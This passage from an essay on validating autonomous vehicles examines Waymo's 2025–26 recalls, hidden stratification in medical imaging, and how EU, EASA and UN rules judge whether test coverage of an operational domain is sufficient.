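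Waymo identified the first known event, on 22 September, through its own monitoring. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritize staying stopped for a bus. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the update. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a question to a human remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

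A robotaxi may pass a stopped school bus because its software has the wrong priorities or because an assistant makes a mistake, and correcting the software's priorities does not prevent the assistant's mistakes. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the 2025 remedy had been adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the update complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

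### Floodwater, closed lanes and a hidden police officer

Waymo filed several more recalls in 2026. One followed an event on 20 April, when an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Despite these limits, videos about a month later showed two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm, and the company paused service in six cities, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

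Closed motorway lanes were a more persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents in which Waymo's cars entered construction zones. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo attributes the incidents to the cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Its update addressed both possibilities and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Motorway trips resumed on 25 June.

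Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, adds that Waymo had already restricted on 6 November where its cars could drive, so the last three incidents happened despite that restriction. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway trips nationwide while it worked on a fix. None of these 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

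"Construction zone" is a single entry on a list, but crews arrange cones, signs and vehicles differently at each site, so a model can be trained on many construction zones and still fail to recognise the next one. Another incident that autumn is a better example of a case that a team might not think of. A Waymo car tried to overtake police who were running a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars slow down together to hold back the traffic behind them.

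A second recall in November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. In May 2026, a Waymo car recognised an officer's signal to stop and waited, but passing traffic then hid the officer. Tiền Phong reports that the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. The software had stopped applying the order while the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

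This is a scenario-level case, like Bogdoll and colleagues' example in which a turning vehicle hides a pedestrian. The system has to remember the order, so more images of officers wouldn't solve the problem.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off its traffic lights. Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights and programmed its cars to treat them as four-way stops, but the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) describes vehicles that stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and cites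 a local report that they blocked intersections.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, and after an hour a new request has 300 others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes.

Testing one car at a time at dark junctions would not reveal this problem, no matter how many junctions the tests covered, because they would leave out the possibility of hundreds of cars needing help at once. Waymo writes that its procedure had worked in smaller outages. It paused the service during the blackout and later began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

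### Was missing data the cause?

Investigators don't usually sort cases into semantic and non-semantic ones, so the second column of this table is an interpretation. The last column lists the causes that investigators or the companies named.

| Case | What was unusual | What had been foreseen | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| White trailer, 2016 | Appearance (non-semantic) | Crossing vehicles, as a limit of the brakes | Trailer not perceived against the sky |
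| Pedestrian with bicycle, 2018 | Known objects in an unexpected place | Pedestrians, but not away from crossings | Omission in the design; changing classification |
| Pedestrian under the car, 2023 | Known object in an unfamiliar form (semantic) | Collisions followed by an emergency stop | Errors about the woman, the impact and the car's position |
| School buses, 2025–26 | Nothing in the scene | Stopped school buses | Wrong priority after an update; a wrong remote answer in one later case |
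| Dark traffic lights, 2025 | The number at once | Single dark signals and smaller outages | Backlog of requests |
| Flooded road, 2026 | Water on a fast road | Floodwater | Car slowed but did not stop |
| Closed lanes, spring 2026 | Arrangement of familiar objects | Construction zones | Wrong priorities, failed recognition or both |
| Hidden officer, 2026 | Sequence of events | Hand signals | Stop order not kept |

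None of the stated causes is a lack of training examples. The closed-lane case is the most likely to involve one, because Waymo considers failed recognition a possible cause. In Tempe, the gap was in the specification. The bus, flood, blackout and hidden-officer cases were mainly failures of planning, rules or remote operation. A count of cells would have shown little wrong with a data set full of stopped school buses, and the cars did stop for them.

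However, these accounts are poor evidence that missing data was unimportant. Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field blank on all three recall forms, for buses, floods and construction zones, and explained the mechanism in detail only for the buses. Software that predicts other road users' behaviour is often learned from data too. If the new prediction method was trained on few examples of long waits beside a school bus, a gap in the data could have caused what looks like a planning error. Outsiders can't check this without access to the training data.

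### Patients hidden within a diagnosis

Medical data can have a similar problem when one label covers patients with very different images. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. In one of their examples, many of the patients labelled as having a collapsed lung in a large public data set of chest X-rays already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A classifier had an AUROC of 87 per cent overall, 94 per cent for patients with a drain and 77 per cent for those without.

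The patients without a drain include those with an untreated collapsed lung, so the classifier was weakest where a warning would be most useful. It may have learned to use the drain as a sign of the disease, just as a driving model might use a cyclist as a sign of a junction if the two always appear together.

Collapsed lungs are foreseen and well represented in the data, but "collapsed lung without a drain" becomes a separate cell only if someone adds the drain as an attribute. The example comes from tests on recorded images, so it shows how a deployed system could fail but doesn't document harm to a patient.

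### How often do such cases occur?

Case reports can show that a failure is possible, but rarely how common it is. The recall report on construction zones lists 13 entries into them but not the number of zones the cars avoided. Waymo's account of the blackout gives the number of dark signals the cars crossed but not the number of cars that got stuck.

Whether an unforeseen case is reported also depends on who notices it, and a near miss on an empty street may leave no public record. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report of one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Injuries also attract attention. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating the collision.

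Before the death in Tempe, Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months. Most were minor, but in one a car hit a bollard in a bicycle lane. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Arizona's authorities had collected no safety information from the companies testing there. Cases that a vehicle handles well are even less visible. If a car stops correctly for an escaped horse, no citation, recall or investigation follows, and perhaps nobody at the company looks at the recording.

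Mileage gives only a rough idea of how often the cars pass stopped school buses illegally. Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week in late 2025, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, so the 12 citations over 50 days work out to about one per 1.2 million miles. But most of those miles included no school bus, and police don't see every violation. The share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally would be more useful. If the 12 citations were the only failures, that share would be 1 in 100 if the cars had met 1,200 stopped buses, and 1 in 10,000 if they had met 120,000.

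## When do standards and regulators accept coverage as sufficient?

The main standards and regulations for road vehicles and aircraft don't set a percentage of the ODD that data or tests must cover. Developers choose their own measures and targets, and an assessor or public authority decides whether the resulting argument is good enough. The argument is usually a safety case, which combines documented evidence with structured reasoning about why the system is acceptably safe.

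### How much risk may remain

ISO 21448, the automotive standard for hazards that arise without a fault, allows for scenarios that developers never find. According to Abrecht and colleagues, Clause 11 requires developers to validate that the residual risk from these unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in the field, both to check the risk estimate and to identify new risks as the world changes. A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles and extends this kind of safety work to data sets. Abrecht and colleagues' list of safety concerns helped inspire it.

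To make "acceptable" testable, developers set an acceptance criterion, which is a limit on harm. From this they derive a validation target, which is the evidence needed to show that the system stays within the limit. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to do both, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of technology. A footnote gives an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

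Showing directly, with 95 per cent confidence, that the death rate is below one per 10 million hours takes 30 million hours of driving without a death, by the rule of three. A hundred vehicles driving day and night would need 34 years. A limit per hour is also stricter per mile for faster vehicles. It allows 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles at 25 miles per hour, but only 0.17 at 60 miles per hour.

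Developers can reduce the work by dividing the limit among conditions. Suppose the shuttle's developers allow 1 per cent of it, or 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, for debris in the lane. The shuttle meets debris once in 1,000 hours, and 1 collision with debris in 1,000 is fatal. The acceptable failure rate f then follows from

10⁻³ × f × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹,

so the shuttle may hit 1 piece of debris in 1,000. Showing this takes 3,000 varied tests without a collision, which is feasible on a track and in simulation.

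Developers also need to reserve part of the limit for unknown conditions, which nobody can stage. If they reserve half, a direct demonstration takes 60 million hours, twice as long as for the whole limit. They could instead count a milder event, such as any hazardous behaviour in a condition that nobody had named. If 1 in 1,000 of these events is fatal, the limit becomes one event in 20,000 hours, and 60,000 hours of representative driving without one would be enough. A hundred vehicles driving around the clock could complete that in 25 days.

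The weak point is the assumed ratio of 1 in 1,000. Developers can use accident records to estimate it for debris, but they have no records of conditions they haven't encountered. If the true ratio is 1 in 10, the same 60,000 hours support a limit a hundred times weaker.

### What EASA asks of the data

EASA's guidance on machine learning applies to the data itself, whereas the road-vehicle rules are mostly about test scenarios. Stefani and colleagues describe four of its objectives:

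| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | Write down quality requirements for all training, validation and test data, including completeness, representativeness and traceable origin |
| DM-07 | Show that the data follows the distribution prescribed for the inputs, and that the data sets are independent of one another |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the test data covers the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness |
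| LM-16 | Show pairwise coverage of the ODD's parameters |

EASA doesn't specify how close a distribution must be to its target, or how to measure completeness in a domain with many parameters. For representativeness, it anticipates standard statistical tests, including chi-squared. Applicants with very large data sets will probably need another measure, and would then have to choose and justify a tolerance.

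The objectives can also conflict. Stefani and colleagues check proportions first and combinations second, because adding data to correct the proportions changes which combinations are present. But adding data to fill in missing combinations changes the proportions again. Adding one example per missing pair has little effect on the proportions of a large data set, but a learned model usually needs many more examples of each pair.

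In late 2025, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, EASA proposed turning its approach into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes this proposal, NPA 2025-07, as the first of two steps. The first proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, so a person is still involved if the system meets an unfamiliar case. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

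### The EU's scenarios for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's regulation is already in force. Its 2022 text, since amended, covers vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking. Manufacturers must use a minimum set of scenarios wherever these are relevant to the ODD.

Some scenarios have exact limits. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle has to avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a threshold. The regulation's values correspond to

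t = v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2,

where v is the difference in speed, β the deceleration under full braking (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ the reaction time (0.1 s) and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 s). At a difference of 60 km/h, t is 1.64 seconds. For a bus with standing passengers, which can't brake as hard, it is 3.63 seconds.

The vehicle must also avoid a visible pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h, if the vehicle is going no faster than 60 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

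Manufacturers must generate further scenarios from recordings and expert knowledge to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations". The regulation's examples of objects and events include animals, debris, shopping carts and pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, a case that Uber's design omitted. Manufacturers shouldn't limit the parameter values for critical scenarios to those already found in databases.

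The regulation does not define "reasonably foreseeable", and whether an event qualifies depends on how specifically it is described. An obstacle in the lane is clearly foreseeable, but a manufacturer might argue that a half-hidden mattress in fog was not. An authority that accepted such arguments would excuse almost any failure.

The approval authority reviews the manufacturer's documents and checks them with selected tests. If the evidence satisfies the authority, the residual risk is legally acceptable for putting the vehicle into service. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life. Approval depends on how the authority judges the manufacturer's argument, so two authorities could reasonably reach different decisions on the same coverage figures.

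### "Reasonable coverage" in the United Nations rules

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and a global technical regulation is for members of the other agreement, including the United States.

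Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the draft global text contains no single performance threshold.

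Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes Regulation 185's paragraphs on coverage. Manufacturers must explain how their scenarios provide "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and state the method, metrics and targets they used. Assessors then consider the combined coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests. Manufacturers can measure coverage of both the test scenarios and the vehicle's behaviour. Measuring behaviour is useful because a test set can include a stopped school bus without checking whether the vehicle keeps waiting.

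Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. This seems too strong, because real-world testing is one of the three sources of evidence in the paragraphs Foretellix quotes, and random driving is the only one that can include conditions nobody has named. But a mileage total alone would be weak evidence of coverage because it doesn't show where or in what conditions the vehicle drove.

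Regulators are still working out what "reasonable" means. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal to evaluate coverage by the operational environment, the vehicle's behavioural competencies, the types of scenario, compliance with the rules of the road, and how these four items depend on one another. According to the proposal, no single item can robustly document coverage.

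The formal guidance may come after the regulation. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, so it could enter into force at the end of January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for possible adoption of the guidance. Because the countries recognise one another's approvals, a lenient interpretation by one country's authority could affect roads in many others.

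Other countries will not necessarily apply the same rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a member of the agreement covering the global text can adopt all or part of it, or notify the forum that it can't. China published its own mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 vehicles on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

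### Proving coverage before release

These texts combine two strategies. Developers can try to show before release that they have covered the domain. They can also release the system in a narrow domain, have it detect unfamiliar inputs and stop safely, and learn from the cases it encounters. Most of the texts require some of each, but they do not specify how much of the safety case may rest on either.

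Coverage is measured only against the developers' description of the domain, so it is weakest as evidence about cases that nobody foresaw. The developers of the system that had trouble with bright yellow clothing could have reported covering every combination of weather and road type without discovering the problem. A high coverage figure might even have discouraged them from looking further.

Defenders can reply that approval requires acceptable risk, which doesn't depend on knowing every case. Testing against a required list of scenarios would also catch some failures in easily named conditions, such as closed lanes, before anyone got hurt. Authorities can add to the list after each accident.

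This reply works for conditions that people can name, and it justifies refusing approval to a developer who hasn't tested them. It doesn't help with the share of the limit reserved for unknown conditions, because developers can rarely do enough random driving before release.

### Detecting what the model doesn't know

For the second strategy, the vehicle must first recognise when it cannot handle a situation. The EU regulation requires it to recognise the boundaries of its ODD, including rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and type of road. People can name all of these conditions, but a vehicle can monitor them correctly and still fail to notice an unfamiliar sign, like the rare European one that Hodge and colleagues describe.

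A detector for unfamiliar inputs could fill this gap, but it would have a coverage problem of its own. Christensen and colleagues excluded neural detectors from their method because a learned detector needs separate training, separate assurance and another ODD. Its developers would have to show that it recognises inputs they haven't anticipated. If they added a second detector to monitor the first, they would have to show the same for the second.

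One way to avoid this is to use a detector that doesn't learn in the same way, such as Christensen and colleagues' formula for the boundary of an ODD, which always gives the same boundary for the same data. They set its threshold with ordinary recordings that they held back, so that the boundary wrongly excludes only a small, chosen share of familiar conditions. This limits false alarms but puts no comparable limit on missed surprises. The method also relies on parameters that someone has chosen, such as temperature and visibility, so it can miss an unfamiliar sign that doesn't change any of them.

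A better reply is that the detector doesn't have to be perfect, because harm requires the model and the detector to fail together. The probability of an undetected error on a drive is

P(unfamiliar) × P(model wrong | unfamiliar) × P(detector misses | unfamiliar and model wrong).

Suppose 1 drive in 250 includes an unfamiliar condition, the model is wrong on 1 per cent of those drives, and the detector misses 5 per cent of unfamiliar conditions. If the two kinds of failure are independent, an undetected error happens on 1 drive in 500,000. Without the detector, the rate would be 1 drive in 25,000.

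The detector and the model may well not fail independently, especially if the detector uses the model's own internal features. A detector with an average miss rate of 5 per cent could still miss every case the model gets wrong, since those make up only 1 per cent of unfamiliar conditions, and it would then provide no protection. Developers therefore have to test the detector specifically on the model's errors. Using a different sensor or a separately trained model for the detector makes shared failures less likely, though fog can impair a camera and a lidar at the same time.

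The vehicle also has to recognise the unfamiliar input early enough to respond safely. The EU regulation calls this response a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle slows to a standstill in the safest possible place. Unless there is a severe failure, it should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At that rate, it needs 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 163 metres from 130 km/h. A town shuttle can usually stop almost anywhere, but a stationary car on a motorway is itself a hazard. Stopped robotaxis also added to the congestion during San Francisco's power cut. The second strategy is therefore much more convincing for slow vehicles in small areas than for vehicles on the open road.

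### Learning from a small fleet

Critics of early release also object that it exposes people on the street to risks the developer doesn't yet understand. A small fleet limits that exposure. Fifty shuttles that each run 12 hours a day drive 219,000 hours a year. Even if their true death rate were ten times the EU's indicative limit, they would cause about one death in five years on average. That is still a serious harm, but it is far smaller than the harm a manufacturer would cause by selling a million cars based on the same wrong safety case.

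The fleet that limits harm also produces evidence slowly. A few years without a death would show almost nothing about whether the shuttles meet the limit, so the operator has to learn from milder events. This fleet would take 100 days to drive the 60,000 hours in the earlier example, and those hours would serve as evidence only if someone noticed every hazardous event.

The law doesn't guarantee that manufacturers will notice when a car mishandles a rare case. UN rules require them to monitor performance continuously and report on it (UN News, 2026). The EU's 2022 text lists events that the vehicle must record, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres, system failures and requests to a remote operator. A car that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus might trigger none of these. In Austin, the car did send a request to a remote assistant, but the assistant's wrong answer would have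 made the event look resolved. Manufacturers therefore need other sources, such as complaints, police reports and random samples of uneventful drives.

Developers also need to decide how an unexpected event affects the safety case. Hodge and colleagues want them to maintain the case throughout the system's life, log evidence that contradicts it, and have a plan for each kind of alert that covers the immediate response, an assessment of its effect and the repair. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, similarly uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show a claim in the safety case is false.

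The shuttle operator could make such a claim precise before release. If hazardous surprises occur no more than once in 20,000 hours, the fleet should average at most about 11 a year, and it should have 20 or more in less than 1 per cent of years. The operator could commit in advance to suspending or restricting the service if the count reached 20 in a year, and to acting sooner if any single event was severe.
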